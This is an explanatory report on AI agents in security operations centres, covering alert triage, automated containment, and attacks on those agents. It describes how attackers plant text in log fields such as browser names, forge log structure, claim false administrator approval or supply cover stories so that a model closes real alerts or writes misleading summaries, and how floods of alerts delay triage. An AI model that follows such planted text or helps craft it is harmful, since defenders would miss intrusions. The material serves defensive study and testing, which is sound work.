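# AI-enabled cyber defence under injection and autonomous privilege-escalation attacks

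## How automated cyber defence works and where AI sits in it

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that monitor an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them. Larger companies, government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure run their own or buy the service from a specialist. SOCs have automated parts of their work since the 2000s, at first with small scripts and later with software that runs a fixed list of steps when a certain kind of alert arrives. Since about 2024 they have also used language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to read alerts and look up further evidence. Some products also cut a machine off from the network or disable an account before anyone has looked at the case.

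Letting software respond on its own makes its errors more harmful and gives attackers a new target. Much of what a SOC reads comes from outside the organisation, so an attacker may have written the text of an email, the name of a file or the address in a web request. Attackers have also begun to run intrusions with language models, which leaves defenders less time to respond and adds to the pressure to automate.

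### The path of an alert

Every case begins with telemetry, the logs, alerts and other records that systems send to defenders. These record events such as logins, programs starting and connections that a firewall refuses. Two kinds of tool turn telemetry into alerts. A SIEM (security information and event management system) is a database that collects telemetry from many systems and raises alerts, usually by matching it against rules that engineers have written. EDR (endpoint detection and response) is software on each machine that reports behaviour and can isolate the machine or stop a process, so it supplies evidence at the start of a case and often carries out the response at the end.

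The next step is triage, which means deciding which alerts are real and which to handle first. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team of analysts can face up to thousands of alerts a day, with one to five minutes for each. Most are harmless. Many are what *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) calls benign triggers, where a rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity behind it is legitimate in that particular network. For example, an administrator who scans the company's own servers sets off the same rule as an attacker would. Only local knowledge can distinguish the two. A "tier-1" analyst, the first to see the alert, has to find that knowledge quickly and then either pass the alert to a more experienced colleague or close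 it, in which case it may never be looked at again.

If the alert seems real, an analyst investigates which machines and accounts it involves. The analyst then starts containment, which means any action that limits an intruder, such as isolating a machine, blocking an address or disabling an account.

Microsoft has published a timed account of an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company with a small SOC, in which software handled everything from detection to isolation without an analyst. Between 08:30 and 09:22 a user opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more code from the attacker's server. That code ran at 09:23:20, and within the same second two detection engines in Defender, Microsoft's family of security products, raised alerts. By 09:25:02 the software had linked the alerts, found no sign that the attacker had reached other machines, and chosen to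 isolate the affected machine. At 09:25:28 that machine could communicate only with Defender's management service. Of the 128 seconds between the code running and isolation, the software took 102 to work out what was happening and what to do, and 26 to isolate the machine. The timestamps separate the stages unusually well, but this is a vendor's account of a success, so it cannot show how often the software gets a case wrong.

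Every SOC, with or without AI, works through the same four stages: observe, interpret, decide and act. Observing means collecting telemetry, including any extra records someone looks up after the alert. Interpreting means working out what the records mean, above all whether they show an attack. Deciding means choosing whether to close the alert, pass it on or start containment. Acting means carrying out that choice through a tool that has the necessary rights. The stages don't always run in order, because an investigator who cannot interpret the first records goes back and collects more.

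### Scripts, playbooks and agents

*Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* (Addington, workshop paper, February 2026) sorts the automation of these steps into three generations. The first, in the 2000s, was scripts, short programs that analysts wrote for single tasks such as adding an address to a block list. Scripts needed constant maintenance and had no information about the state of the network, so a script would block a payment server just as it would an attacker's machine.

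Playbooks came next, from about 2015 according to Addington. They run on software called SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response). A playbook works like a flow chart. When a user reports a suspicious email, it might look up the sender, search for other copies of the message, delete them and open a ticket. Engineers can test every branch in advance, but the playbook has no branch for a case that nobody foresaw. *AgentSOC* (2026), which describes a prototype, also criticises static playbooks for struggling to tell high-impact interventions from low-impact ones, a distinction that matters for containment.

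The newest kind of automated defence is the agent, a language model that investigates alerts with tools and may carry out responses. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that separates an agent from a plain chatbot. Instead of following a prewritten sequence, the agent observes the current state, selects an action such as a database query, executes it, and reasons over the result before choosing the next action.

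Google's triage agent, for example, starts by default five minutes after an alert so that late records can arrive, according to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*. It first checks whether the alert is plainly harmless and stops if it is. Otherwise, it compares addresses and files with Google's threat intelligence, checks how common they are in the customer's network, and reconstructs which program started which. It then looks for gaps in its findings and writes new searches to fill them. An investigation takes 60 seconds on average and 20 minutes at most, and ends in a verdict of true or false positive with a stated level of confidence.

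Agents have mostly been added to playbooks rather than replacing them. CrowdStrike, a large EDR vendor, lets customers insert language models into its playbook software to handle messy data that used to break fixed workflows. At QNET, too, a playbook carried out the isolation. Microsoft attributes the preceding judgement to "AI-driven correlation" and does not mention a language model. A product labelled "AI" may therefore use a language model at the interpret step, the decide step, both, or neither.

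### A score and a reading

SOCs used machine learning long before language models, and the older kind fails in different ways. A statistical detector turns activity into numbers (how many logins, at what hour, to how many machines), scores them against a learned model of normal behaviour, and raises an alert if the score exceeds a threshold. Zhao and colleagues point out that this method flags deviations without confirming that they are threats, and that it degrades as the network's normal behaviour changes. A company that moves to a new backup system, for example, may get a week of false alarms. To avoid detection, an attacker has to keep their activity close to normal, which usually slows them down or limits their reach.

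A language model takes in text such as an email, a command line or a log entry and produces a written conclusion. This allows it to use evidence that no one has turned into numbers, and to give a reason that an analyst can check. It can also hallucinate, or state falsehoods fluently, and *The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity* (2025) treats some hallucination as intrinsic to models that generalise from their training data. Attackers may also be able to sway the model's verdict by putting a sentence in a file name, which is easier than changing their behaviour. This is possible because the model interprets the sentence's meaning, whereas a detector that counts logins treats it only as a string.

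Agents add another source of error because they choose their own evidence. A detector always processes the inputs its designers chose, whereas an agent may search the wrong hour or the wrong machine, find nothing, and draw a conclusion from the empty result.

### What products did without approval in 2026

Products on sale in 2026 have quite different degrees of autonomy, according to their documentation. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent runs automatically whenever a supported alert appears. Microsoft says the agent's earlier version, which handled phishing, used language models. The agent marks alerts it judges false as false positives and resolves them, but leaves the incident open for an analyst if it judges the alert real, so people still handle containment. It was generally available for emails that users report as phishing or malware, but still in preview, the stage at which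 customers try an unfinished product, for alerts about cloud systems and user identities. Google's agent also delivers verdicts and suggests next steps. Ramsey and Chakravarty (2026), in *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents*, claim that it has investigated more than 5 million alerts and does in a minute what takes an analyst about thirty. They listed the function that connects agents to containment playbooks as a preview.

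Other products go further and contain the attack. Microsoft's "attack disruption", the function used at QNET, isolates machines and disables accounts on its own. Microsoft tells customers that it does this even for machine groups set to the "semi" automation level, which an administrator might expect to require approval, and that only groups set to no automated response are excluded. Help Net Security's *Blackpoint AI SOC Agent autonomously contains identity-based attacks* (2026) reports that Blackpoint, a managed security provider, released an agent in July that contains compromised Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts, which the company says takes less than two minutes on average.

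SentinelOne, another EDR vendor, announced in August that its Purple AI would investigate, reach verdicts and execute responses within limits the customer sets. *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the company's figure of 8,500 critical investigations a day, which does not include responses. Some of the workflow functions were not yet generally available. In CrowdStrike's *Charlotte Agentic SOAR*, customers set the level of autonomy for each workflow, from human approval of each step to fully autonomous execution.

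It is harder to say how many customers use the upper settings. Strike48, a security start-up, polled 534 security and IT leaders in Britain, Canada and the United States. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* reports that 74% had deployed agents in their SOC, up from 36% in May. The rise is so steep that differences between the two samples may explain part of it. Only 30% allowed high or full autonomy, while 23% let agents act within defined boundaries and 47% kept people executing or approving the actions.

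*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports similar findings from interviews with 25 SOC practitioners at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports and summarising threat intelligence, but a majority rejected them for detection and incident analysis. Many of the interviews predate the products above, so some practitioners may have changed their minds. They also said competitive pressure left them little choice about adoption, which suggests that organisations may deploy the models before practitioners trust them.

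### Why a defence agent needs so much access

An analyst can seldom resolve an alert without other records. To interpret a strange login, the analyst needs to see the user's other logins, the machine's recent activity and perhaps an email from the day before. An agent that takes over the first half-hour of this work needs the same records. Microsoft's phishing triage agent requires permission to read the content and metadata of emails and to manage alerts. The default list of log types for Google's agent covers firewalls, cloud services, identity systems and endpoint software from dozens of vendors. The agent also needs permanent access because alerts arrive at night. Microsoft notes that an ordinary user account assigned to its agent cannot use the tools that grant administrators temporary rights, because those tools do not support long-term background operation.

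Acting requires even stronger rights. To disable an account in a Windows network, software must change a record on the domain controller, the server that verifies users' identities. Domain controllers are Tier-0 assets, meaning that control of the whole network depends on them. By default, Microsoft's identity sensor makes the change by impersonating the controller's LocalSystem account, one of the most powerful accounts on the machine. It needs such strong rights to be able to lock out a compromised administrator. Some designs go further and put a language model directly in charge of such tools. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) considers an agent connected to the part of a SIEM that executes commands on other machines, and calls naive integration of this kind unsafe. Addington's threat model treats the agent as a highly privileged user whom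 an attacker may be able to steer.

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that the model follows as an instruction, although no authorised person gave it. It works because the model fails to keep instructions apart from data, a weakness that *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls "instruction boundary collapse". A defence agent is exposed to prompt injection at the observe step, because its job is to read what attackers write.

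Privilege escalation means gaining rights that one's account was not meant to have. It is vertical when an intruder moves from an account with few rights to one with more, such as from user to administrator, and horizontal when the intruder gains access to another account at the same level. Intruders combine it with lateral movement, going from one compromised machine or service to another in the same network. The attacker may be a person or an intrusion agent, which is a language model that uses tools to carry out steps of an attack with little or no human direction. Either kind of attacker could benefit from gaining the defence agent's own rights. Nie and colleagues, who reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers on security agents, concluded that researchers have learned to make agents that act but have not yet set firm limits on what those agents may do.

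### Wrong judgements and wrong actions

A wrong judgement occurs at the interpret step, when the software classifies an attack as routine activity or routine activity as an attack. A wrong action is a response that does needless damage or fails to stop the intruder, and it can follow even a correct judgement.

Tsegai and colleagues measured how well language models judge alerts when nobody is trying to deceive them. They replayed four days of recorded telemetry through a working SIEM and gave a language model 1,247 alerts, one at a time, under five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning. An attack in the recording produced 225 of the alerts. The best approach missed 40.4% of those and the worst missed 70.2%. Empty searches contributed heavily to the misses. When an agent's own searches returned no records, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Telling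 the model to review its own decision made the results worse. One approach that did this corrected 16 errors but turned 79 correct decisions into wrong ones.

The researchers then built a system in which a separate agent challenges each proposed decision and closing an alert requires stronger evidence than passing it to an analyst. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It sent analysts 18.4% of all alerts, only slightly more than the 18.0% that belonged to the attack, so the improvement did not come from escalating everything. But the test was narrow, because two rules about rejected web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and only two alerts concerned privilege escalation. The test therefore provides substantial evidence about how agents handle an intruder's early scanning but very little about the later stages, where containment matters most.

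Addington's example of the other kind of error is an agent that correctly detects an intruder smuggling data out through DNS, the service that translates names into network addresses, but responds by blocking the DNS server. This stops the leak but also halts most of the company's work. *OpenSec* (2026), a benchmark for incident-response agents, illustrates the gap between classifying alerts and responding to them with a hypothetical model that classifies 94% of alerts correctly but carries out containment on 97% of them. Containment of a legitimate machine, account or service is called false containment.

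Vendors' accuracy figures mostly measure judgement. Microsoft, for example, claims to isolate devices only on verdicts held to 99% precision, so about one such verdict in a hundred would be a false alarm. Precision does not account for attacks that never reached such a verdict, nor does it measure whether isolation was a proportionate response to those that did.

People also notice a wrongly isolated laptop sooner than a wrongly closed alert, because the laptop's owner complains within minutes and nobody complains about the alert. An administrator can then release the laptop, and Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains how to lift a containment or re-enable an account. Thurner and colleagues found practitioners' worries shifting from the false alarms that fill their days to the attacks they might miss once they rely on a model to sort alerts.

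## Text planted in logs that makes the AI overlook an attack

An attacker who expects a language model to sort the alerts can try to make it miss an attack through prompt injection in logs, which means writing a sentence into a record that the model will later process. The sentence might claim that the SOC's administrator has already approved the activity, or imitate the end of the record and add a verdict. The attacker needs no access to the model and often no account on the victim's network.

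### Why logs contain text from attackers

A web server records every request it receives. The server supplies part of each record, such as the time and its response code, but the visitor supplies the rest, including the requested web address and the browser name, or "User-Agent". The User-Agent is free text that nobody verifies, so an attacker's program can put any sentence there. Similarly, a login service that refuses an attempt records whatever username someone typed, even if no such user exists, and a DNS server records the domain names that machines ask it to look up. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) also lists the body of a web request and the raw text of a log message among the fields an attacker can write.

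Defenders can't discard these fields, because the fields hold the evidence of an attack. An attempt to break into a database through a website shows up in the web address, and a long run of odd usernames shows that someone is guessing passwords. Pandey and Bhujang point out that attackers can therefore rely on the defenders' own logging to deliver text to the model. A SOC collects hostile requests by design, whereas an instruction hidden in a web page or document works only if the victim's model opens it. A single request can contain both the attack and the text meant to make the AI dismiss it.

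Blocking a request does not remove the planted text, because firewalls also log what they block. SC Media reports that researchers from the security company Tenet demonstrated this at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas, using a request with text planted in its browser name. Cloudflare's web firewall blocked the request but logged the text, and an AI agent later read it.

Attackers can also plant text in logs through error messages, because an application that receives input it cannot process often logs an error that repeats the input. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, built a tool that does this by sending malformed requests to a system's public pages, with no prior knowledge of how the system works inside. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) points out that in cloud services, too, any user whose input causes an error can write to the logs.

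In *Log poisoning in AI agents*, Kerkhofs (2026) examined OpenClaw, an AI assistant with deep access to its user's computer. Kerkhofs found that outsiders could use the browser name and a similar field to write nearly 15 kilobytes into OpenClaw's logs, enough for more than 2,000 words of English.

Attackers tampered with logs long before language models existed. In classic log injection, they insert special characters that forge an extra line or cut a record short. Defenders respond by checking the format and neutralising those characters. Pasquini and colleagues explain that these defences do not stop text aimed at a model, because an ordinary English sentence leaves the format intact and a log containing one can pass every format check.

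### From a browser name to the model's input

Suppose an attacker sends a company's website a request with an attack on the database in its address and, in place of the browser name, a sentence saying that the security team has approved this traffic. The web server writes both into one line of its log. A program forwards the line to the SIEM, which splits it into named fields such as time, address and browser name. A detection rule recognises the attack in the address and raises an alert, which includes the browser name because an analyst may want it. Software then copies the alert into the model's prompt below the SOC's instructions for judging alerts, so the model receives those instructions and the attacker's sentence as one continuous text.

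In this example, the model sees the planted sentence only because the rule has already detected the attack. The attacker put the sentence there to get the alert closed. An agent that searches the logs on its own can also find planted text in records that never raised an alert.

Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC*, traced this route through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. They identify two places where data passes into a more trusted part of the system: where the SIEM takes in telemetry, and where the alert enters the model's prompt. They consider the second more critical. They also describe a route that does not involve the victim's logs. Many SIEMs look up suspicious addresses in threat intelligence lists, and outsiders can contribute to some of these. An attacker could submit an address with an instruction in its description. The instruction has no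 effect until a later alert leads the SIEM to look up that address and add the description to the case.

Text planted in logs has worked against Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's commercial assistant for people who run systems on its cloud service. The assistant can summarise log entries. Tenable (2025), a security company, sent a cloud service a request with text planted in the browser name, and the service stored it in the customer's logs. The customer only had to ask the assistant an ordinary question about recent activity for the model to follow the planted text. The customer would have seen that text only by opening a link to the full log entry. Google has since fixed the flaw (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

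Planted text can also fail to reach the model intact. A SIEM may shorten long fields or alter their characters, and an AI tool that retrieves only some of the records may miss the poisoned one. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* describes a test of log summaries in which planted text had no effect when the tool did not retrieve the log that held it. An attack success rate of 0% therefore doesn't show that the model would have resisted the text, because the model may never have received it.

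In *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at DEF CON 34 in 2026, Seymour catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that get through ingestion into a company's production SIEM, then tested each one to see whether planted text reaches the agents behind the SIEM and steers them. The possible results he names are suppressed detections, investigations of decoys, agents that cannot reach any conclusion, and tool calls that the attacker directs. It would be sensible for a SOC to run the same two-step test on itself, since only fields that reach the model need a defence against injection, and their effect may differ from one agent to the next.

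### Why the model has no firm boundary between data and instructions

Security engineers have already solved a similar problem, called SQL injection. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. A carelessly written website builds its query by pasting a visitor's input into a prewritten command, so a visitor who types SQL instead of a name can change what the command does. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the website sends the database a command with an empty slot and sends the visitor's input separately. The database interprets the command without the input and treats the input as a value, whatever it contains.

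In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent of the slot that keeps data separate from instructions in a parameterised SQL query. A model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. The SOC's instructions and the attacker's sentence are both earlier tokens that influence the prediction. Developers can train a model to favour instructions or mark some text as data, but in his view these methods try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as fully as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

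He instead proposes a comparison with the confused deputy, a program with legitimate rights that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to limit the damage. In triage, the model's most important right is the modest one of closing alerts, because an attacker who can exploit it needs no other right to hide an attack.

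David C argues from how models work, without offering an experiment. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) supplies some of the missing evidence. Developers wrap each part of a prompt in tags that state its role, such as user text, tool output or the model's own reasoning, and train the model to give each role a different degree of authority. To test whether the model's internal state follows those tags, the researchers put identical passages inside different tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which tag a passage had. They then applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening. Under the correct tags, passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as "reasoning". They scored 83% with all tags removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as user text. In that model, the style of a passage determined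 its apparent role and the tag hardly mattered.

Role confusion also predicts whether these attacks succeed. Ye and colleagues used planted text in 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data. The success rate was 2% where the classifier found the least confusion about roles and 70% where it found the most. In a separate test, they planted false "reasoning" that justified a forbidden request, and 61% of attempts succeeded. When they reworded it so that it made the same argument but no longer sounded like the model's own reasoning, the success rate fell to 10%.

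This explains why a log entry that sounds like an administrator's note can influence the model even when the prompt labels it as log data. It also suggests why some crude attacks no longer work. Ye and colleagues believe that current defences rely mostly on the model having learned familiar attack phrases, rather than on it recognising where a text comes from, which would protect it against any wording.

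Planted sentences can fail even without a firm boundary. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes separators, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering that does "not create a hard security boundary". How much they help depends on the model, the task and the wording of the attack, so their effect needs to be measured.

### Forty-eight combinations of attack, defence and task

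Pandey and Bhujang measured the effect of planted text in SOC logs in May 2026. They generated 200 artificial log entries for each condition, 120 from attacks and 80 from harmless activity. The attacks included password guessing, attempts to break into databases and data smuggled out through DNS. They planted text in one randomly chosen attacker-controlled field of each attack entry and left the harmless entries alone. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then processed the entries.

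The planted text took four forms. A direct override is an instruction to the model to disregard its earlier instructions. A false claim of authority is a statement that the entry is approved, written as if it came from someone like the SOC's administrator. Forged structure imitates the marks that end a log entry and adds what looks like an official verdict. Disguised text is an instruction made to look like encoded data.

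The model had one of three tasks: labelling log entries as harmless or malicious, summarising the incident, or recommending a response. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model labelled a malicious entry harmless or advised against acting. They counted a summary as corrupted if it accepted the planted instruction, left out the attack, or judged the activity harmless when the log contradicted this.

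Each task ran under four levels of defence. The lowest pasted the log fields into the prompt as plain text. The second wrapped each field in tags and warned the model that the contents were untrusted data. The third also removed suspicious phrases before the model received them. The fourth, constrained output, kept the tags and warning but restricted the answer to a fixed label or a prewritten sentence. Four texts, three tasks and four levels of defence make 48 combinations.

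The table gives the share of attack entries on which the planted text succeeded, without any defence and with constrained output.

| Planted text | Labels, no defence | Labels, constrained | Summaries, no defence | Summaries, constrained | Advice, no defence | Advice, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% | 9% | 1% |
| False authority | 68% | 33% | 49% | 24% | 34% | 20% |
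| Forged structure | 17% | 16% | 96% | 38% | 39% | 10% |
| Disguised text | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Direct overrides, the best-known form of prompt injection, never changed a label. Pandey and Bhujang suppose that developers have trained models specifically against the familiar phrases, which fits the account of Ye and colleagues. The overrides and disguised texts also serve as a rough control. The model labelled none of those attack entries benign, so it could recognise the attacks, and the 68% for false authority must come mostly from the claim of authority itself.

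The result makes older knowledge a poor guide. The researchers' simple simulator of an AI analyst, based on earlier research, predicted that direct overrides would hide 92% of the attacks from an undefended model. A SOC that tests its agent only with phrases from the period of that earlier research would learn very little from the perfect score it would get.

Across all tasks and texts, the average success rate fell from 26.6% without defences to 17.3% with tags and a warning, 13.2% with phrase removal and 11.8% with constrained output. These averages understate the risk, because half of the planted texts hardly ever worked at any level of defence and an attacker would not choose them. For false authority and forged structure alone, the averages in the table work out at about 50% without defences and 24% with constrained output.

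The defences also combined less well than the averages suggest. Tags and a warning reduced the success rate of false authority against labels from 68% to 15%, but the rate rose to 22% with phrase removal and to 33% with constrained output. With 120 attack entries per condition, chance can shift a rate by 7 to 9 percentage points, so it could explain the rise from 15% to 22% but is less likely to explain the rise to 33%. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a model with only a few permitted answers is more susceptible to claims of authority, but they did not test this explanation. Restricting the answers prevents the attacker from dictating what the model writes, but the planted text can still influence which answer the model chooses.

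A more basic weakness of phrase removal is that an attacker can reword an instruction without limit, so David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases. An experiment by Gazani and colleagues supports his warning. Their fixed patterns caught 3 of 20 injections, while a language model that examined the meaning of each alert caught 18. The sample is small, and the checking model can also be manipulated.

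### Why a search for the word "benign" misses corrupted summaries

An organisation might try to catch successful injections by monitoring its AI's output. The obvious check is to look for attacks that the model has classified as benign. This works for labels, at least in principle, because a manipulated label has to be one of a few known words, and the monitor can compare it with the severity of the rule that raised the alert.

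Searching the model's summaries for the word "benign" would miss nearly all of the corrupted ones. With forged structure and no defences, the planted text corrupted 96% of the summaries, yet the researchers counted an explicit benign label in 0%. Instead, the model left the attack out, described it in milder terms or concluded that nobody needed to act. The model did use the word in one summary that the researchers reproduce, where it described an obvious attack on a database as routine traffic, so a search would sometimes find something.

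The difference arises because labelling an entry requires only one choice, and the signs of attack in the entry push the model strongly towards "malicious". To summarise the entry, the model must also decide which facts matter, what to leave out and how certain to sound. Planted text can influence any of these choices without leaving a word that a monitor could search for. LevelBlue, a security company, demonstrated another variant, in which text in a browser name made a log summary give a false source address. Such a summary may still describe an attack, but it directs the analyst to the wrong machine.

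Someone has to compare a summary with the underlying records to notice that it is corrupted, and the SOC introduced summaries to save people that work. Pandey and Bhujang recommend requiring the model to cite the specific fields behind any verdict that activity is harmless, and having software keep a record of where each field came from and who could have written it. An analyst could then see that the only evidence for "approved by the administrator" came from a browser name.

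### Newer models, real tools and longer logs

Pandey and Bhujang describe their figures as a snapshot, and their experiment was narrow. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and a SOC in late 2026 can choose from far stronger models. The logs were artificial and lacked the truncated fields and vendor-specific oddities of real ones. The attacker sent fixed texts and never adjusted them after a failure. The model had no tools, so it could not look up other records that might have exposed a false claim, but an attacker also had no tools to misuse. Some of these limits could have made the measured risk too high and others too low, so the true risk may not be lower.

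Evidence from outside the SOC suggests that newer models resist these attacks better. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised* reports on a three-week competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents through text hidden in the data those agents processed. The agents ran on 13 frontier models and did tasks such as handling email and writing code. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and contestants kept finding successful attacks at a roughly constant rate until the end. An attempt counted as successful only if the agent carried out a harmful action and concealed it from the user. An attacker who wants an alert closed needs less than that, so attacks on triage may succeed more often.

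Nakajima tested an agent that had real investigative tools in *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a 2026 talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference. The agent used Velociraptor, a program that collects evidence from an organisation's machines, to look for signs of an intruder on a Windows computer. The attacker had already compromised that computer and hidden text in the settings of a scheduled task. The text imitated the end of the tool's output, then gave a fake order from an administrator to report that all was well.

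Nakajima ran 800 trials with four models and four wordings of the analyst's request, from formal to casual. Against Qwen3-235B, the attack never succeeded with the most formal wording, but it succeeded in every trial with each of the two intermediate wordings and in 98% with the most casual one. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded in 34% of trials at worst. With the most formal wording, the attack never succeeded against three of the models and succeeded in 12% of trials against gpt-oss-120B. A success rate quoted for a model alone is therefore of little use, because an analyst in a hurry can change it greatly by asking for "a quick look".

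He attributes the protection to the fixed data format that the formal request required. But that request also listed signs to look for, including odd file locations and unusually high privileges, whereas the casual one asked only whether anything seemed suspicious. The instructions may therefore explain part of the protection. Constrained output gave much weaker protection in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, which is another reason not to rely on the format alone.

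In a larger study from July 2026, *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a model processes many log entries together. They assembled 12,847 entries and tested three language models in commercial use. Of these entries, 2,569 contained planted text meant to conceal activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output. Without defences, the planted text succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and 88.2% in the worst case. This average is about three times Pandey and Bhujang's undefended average, but the two are not directly comparable, because Pandey and Bhujang included two kinds of text that almost never worked, and the larger study included aims other than hiding an attack.

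Karanjai and colleagues also split a planted text across several log entries. A filter that examines one entry at a time finds only harmless fragments, but the model receives the entries together and can combine them. The split text worked 76.4% of the time, so splitting it makes the attack only slightly less effective. Pandey and Bhujang could not have observed this because their model handled each entry separately.

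The same study then combined input filters, stricter prompts and checks on the output. Together these reduced successful attacks by 90.4%, leaving a success rate of 8.4%, or about one attempt in twelve. An attacker who can send thousands of requests at almost no cost can keep trying until one succeeds, although each failed attempt leaves planted text in the logs for someone to find.

### Planted text that gives no orders

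All these defences look for text that behaves like an instruction, but an attacker can plant text that contains no instructions. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a company modelled on Google's published infrastructure and told the triage model to treat every field of an alert as untrusted data. Fixed strings that resembled instructions rarely worked on newer models and never worked on Google's Gemini 4. Cover stories worked much better. A cover story gives an innocent explanation for the suspicious activity, for example by presenting a large data transfer as a planned backup.

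On the first attempt, cover stories led the model to close 22% of the attack cases. An attacker who could revise the story up to seven times succeeded in 56%. The attacker's success rate fell to 30% when a fixed rule let the model close an alert only if its confidence was high and the alert's risk score was not. Assuming repeated revision favours the attacker, since a SOC does not tell intruders which of their alerts it has closed, but an intruder who remains connected can make a good guess. Even without cover stories, the models in this simulation wrongly dismissed between 31% and 44% of the attack cases they received.

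Cover stories show a limit of the comparison with SQL. A parameterised query stops a visitor from changing the database's command, but not from entering a false name. A model that separated data from instructions perfectly would still have to decide whether to believe the data. Pasquini and colleagues found the same weakness in agents that repair faulty IT systems. They planted plausible but wrong explanations of an error, and the agents accepted them as a diagnosis. The planted text also got past commercial filters for prompt injection. A human analyst might believe such a story too, but can phone the backup team to check it, whereas an agent can check only what its tools reach.

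Mistakes caused by planted text are hard to recognise afterwards. For *The Weight of Evidence*, another poster at DEF CON 34, Wilson built a triage agent and altered exactly one piece of evidence in each trial. A single attacker-controlled field could change the verdict. The agent's written reasoning stayed coherent even when the verdict was wrong, so reading its explanation is a weak safeguard.

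An intruder usually has to hide more than one alert, because a longer attack sets off several rules on several machines, and a single alert that reaches an analyst can expose the rest. The defender's advantage shrinks if one model summarises the whole incident, since text planted in any record can then affect the account of all of them. Wilson advises SOCs to begin by monitoring silent closures, the alerts an agent dismisses without anyone seeing them. A wrong escalation at least reaches an analyst, who can correct it.

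## Overload, and text that makes the AI stop its analysis

An attack can also go unnoticed because the defence does not reach a verdict in time. An attacker can cause this by giving the triage system more work than it can handle, or by planting text that makes a language model stop its analysis or refuse to start.

### Flooding a detector

Overload is the older method. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, studied network intrusion detectors, programs that search copies of network traffic for signs of attack. They explained how an attacker could use up a detector's processor time, memory, disk space or network capacity with meaningless traffic. A detector tends to run out of resources before the machines it protects because it has to follow the traffic of all of them. An efficient attacker would find the operation that uses the most of the detector's resources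 and trigger it repeatedly. In 1998, one such operation was reassembling messages that arrived in many tiny pieces.

Engineers used the distinction between failing closed and failing open mainly for firewalls, but it also applies to detectors and AI triage. A system fails closed if a crash leaves the network protected, as when a broken firewall blocks all traffic. It fails open if a crash removes the protection but leaves the network running. Detectors that only watch traffic fail open, so an attacker who disables one can carry on as if it did not exist. AI triage usually fails open too, because the accounts and machines in an alert keep working while the alert waits in a queue.

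### A backlog of 1,000 alerts

Suppose a defence agent normally receives 400 alerts an hour and can handle 600, as many as 50 analysts could handle at five minutes an alert. An attacker then triggers another 400 an hour, perhaps by scanning the company's public websites. The agent now receives 800 an hour, so its backlog grows by 200 an hour and reaches 1,000 after five hours. If the agent takes alerts in order of arrival, a real alert that comes in at that point waits 100 minutes (1,000/600 hours). The software at QNET, by comparison, needed about two minutes to isolate a machine.

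If the attacker stops after five hours, the delays continue, because the agent has spare capacity for only 200 alerts an hour and needs another five hours to clear the backlog. An attacker who added only 150 alerts an hour would achieve very little, because the total of 550 would stay within the agent's capacity.

Some alerts take far longer to investigate than others, so an attacker can cause the same delay with fewer of them. Google's triage agent, for instance, usually spends one minute on a case but may spend 20. If the agent in the example runs ten investigations at once and each takes a minute, it has 600 minutes of investigation time per hour, and the normal alerts use 400 of them. The attacker could use another 400 minutes with 20 well-chosen alerts that take 20 minutes each, instead of 400 ordinary ones. The 1998 advice about resource-intensive operations therefore also applies to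 an agent that decides how long to keep searching.

A priority queue, which handles the most severe alerts first, protects a real alert only if that alert ranks above the attacker's. If all the attacker's alerts rank above the normal ones, each hour the agent handles the attacker's 400 first and has time for only 200 of the 400 normal alerts. A normal alert that arrives after five hours would wait about five hours instead of 100 minutes. A SOC can reduce this risk by reserving part of the agent's capacity for lower-ranked alerts, or by raising an alert's rank as it waits.

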